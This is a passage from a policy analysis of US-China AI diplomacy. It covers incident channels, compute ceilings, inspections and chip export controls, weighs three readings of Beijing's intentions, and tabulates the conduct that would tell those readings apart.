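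A working channel could still help an honest government report a rogue company before foreigners found it. To do that, the official at the Chinese end would need to know what Chinese companies were running. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that unless both countries' agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up, the leaders' agreement will produce "a channel rather than a process".

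### Compute limits, inspections and chip controls

Beijing has not publicly supported or opposed a ceiling on training compute. The eight results it listed in September include no limit on training and no inspections. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which set out its general principles, called for AI to remain under human control and opposed exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold back other countries' AI. After the September summit, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated that the United Nations should have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

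This silence is poor evidence that Beijing would refuse a limit, because no government has formally offered it one. Washington has rejected slowing down, so Chinese diplomats have had no reason to reveal what they would accept. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, told reporters before Shenzhen that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

Inspection has slightly more support, at least in private. Several people Graylin met suggested, without his prompting, an international standard for safety evaluation modeled on the IAEA. They were speaking unofficially and meant testing AI models, and nobody in Graylin's account suggested inspecting chips.

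By contrast, Beijing is openly hostile to American chip controls. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries. Exporters now need licenses to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except for companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Beijing's account of the Shenzhen meeting, published three days later, did not mention chips. In it, Xi spoke of managing differences that the two sides could not yet resolve.

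If the new rule works, some developers that now rent chips abroad would have to train their models in China, where officials can monitor the training. That could make an AI limit easier for Beijing to enforce. It could also make Beijing less willing to accept one, because it would have more reason to suspect that a compute ceiling was another way to hold China back.

The most common request from the Chinese contacts Graylin met was for Washington to take companies such as Alibaba and Tencent off its restriction lists. They also wanted access to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Some argued that chip controls make AI less safe because laboratories short of computing power cut back on testing. This may be partly true, but a laboratory that wanted more chips would also have reason to say it. Asia Times (2026) reported a different argument from Chinese commentators, that more curbs will only speed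 up self-sufficiency.

### Three ways to read Beijing

**Beijing will restrain AI only where it threatens the Party's control.** This explains regulators' behavior better than any other account. They made chatbots pass tests on political content before they authorized any laboratory to test for loss of control. It also explains why officials would tolerate a weak framework on extreme risks while enforcing rules on speech. There is still some hope for an AI limit, because an AI system that escaped human control would threaten the Party too. The disagreement is therefore about whether Chinese leaders think that could really happen. Xi's keynote suggests they take the risk more seriously than before, but they have not yet made any company sacrifice anything to reduce it.

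**Beijing would accept mutual limits that did not freeze an American lead.** Chinese complaints about chip controls and Dong's wish for jointly designed checks both fit this view. A treaty that froze every country's chip stock would lock in a huge disadvantage for China, which has about 5.5% of the world's frontier AI chips by Epoch's count. A ceiling on single training runs would be the same for both countries, but American companies would still have more chips for experiments and for serving users, and would keep any model they had already trained above the ceiling. Beijing would probably ask for rules on those models, or for access to chips in return.

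The weakness of this view is that it rests mostly on what China wants from Washington. None of the requests Graylin heard came with an offer to cap training, and a government that only wanted to catch up would make the same requests. His contacts also doubted that the United States would honor an agreement, so Beijing might hold back even if it were sincere.

Beijing's statements about AI safety are mainly diplomacy. CnAISDA's work abroad is the best institutional evidence for this, and China's first official AI talks with the Biden administration, held in Geneva in 2024, also support it. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the technology and planning ministries, MIIT and the CAC played only supporting roles. China seemed to value the talks as a way to steady the relationship, much as it had used climate talks, while Washington sent officials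 responsible for security and technology.

China's climate policy also weakens a purely cynical reading of Beijing's statements. Chinese leaders took years to turn climate diplomacy into carbon targets that affect provincial officials' careers, and they did so partly because clean energy became a profitable industry. AI restraint has no comparable industry behind it. Graylin thinks the skeptics are right about Beijing's motives but wrong to dismiss the results. He points to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which American and Soviet officials signed while expecting to remain enemies. A shared list of incidents and jointly recognized tests would give outsiders something to check, whatever Beijing's reasons for accepting them.

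### Conduct that would tell them apart

Speeches do little to distinguish between these explanations because Chinese leaders would talk about human control under all of them. Suppose a foreign government thought the three explanations equally likely and estimated a 40% chance that Beijing would admit inspectors to one civilian computing center if it would accept fair mutual limits, but a 5% chance under either of the other explanations. If Beijing then admitted the inspectors, the probability that it would accept fair limits would rise from a third to 80%. A speech that was equally likely under all three explanations would leave that probability at a third. These numbers are invented to illustrate why outsiders could learn more from a small concession than from years of summit statements.

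| Conduct | If Beijing guards only its own control | If it would accept fair mutual limits | If safety language is diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials hold back a strong Chinese model after it fails a loss-of-control test | Plausible, if they saw a threat to the Party | Less likely unless Washington did the same | Unlikely |
| Beijing proposes a specific ceiling and says what it wants in return | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely |
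| Foreign inspectors enter a civilian computing center | Unlikely | Plausible, if American sites opened too | Unlikely |
| Beijing reports an AI incident before foreigners discover it | Unlikely | Plausible | Unlikely, unless the incident was minor |
| The incident channel stays open during a serious dispute | Possible, if officials found it useful | Likely | Unlikely |

Any one of these would still be open to interpretation. Beijing might propose a ceiling it expected Washington to reject, or admit inspectors to a site it had prepared for them. A proposal would be more convincing if Chinese companies had already begun to comply with it at home, and an inspection would be more convincing if the inspectors had chosen the site.

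The last test, whether Beijing keeps the AI talks going during a dispute, may come soonest. In a similar situation in 2022, Beijing suspended drug talks over Taiwan. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the present trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027. Beijing has already threatened countermeasures over the November chip rule. If it retaliated but kept sending technical officials to the AI talks, the diplomatic explanation would look weaker.
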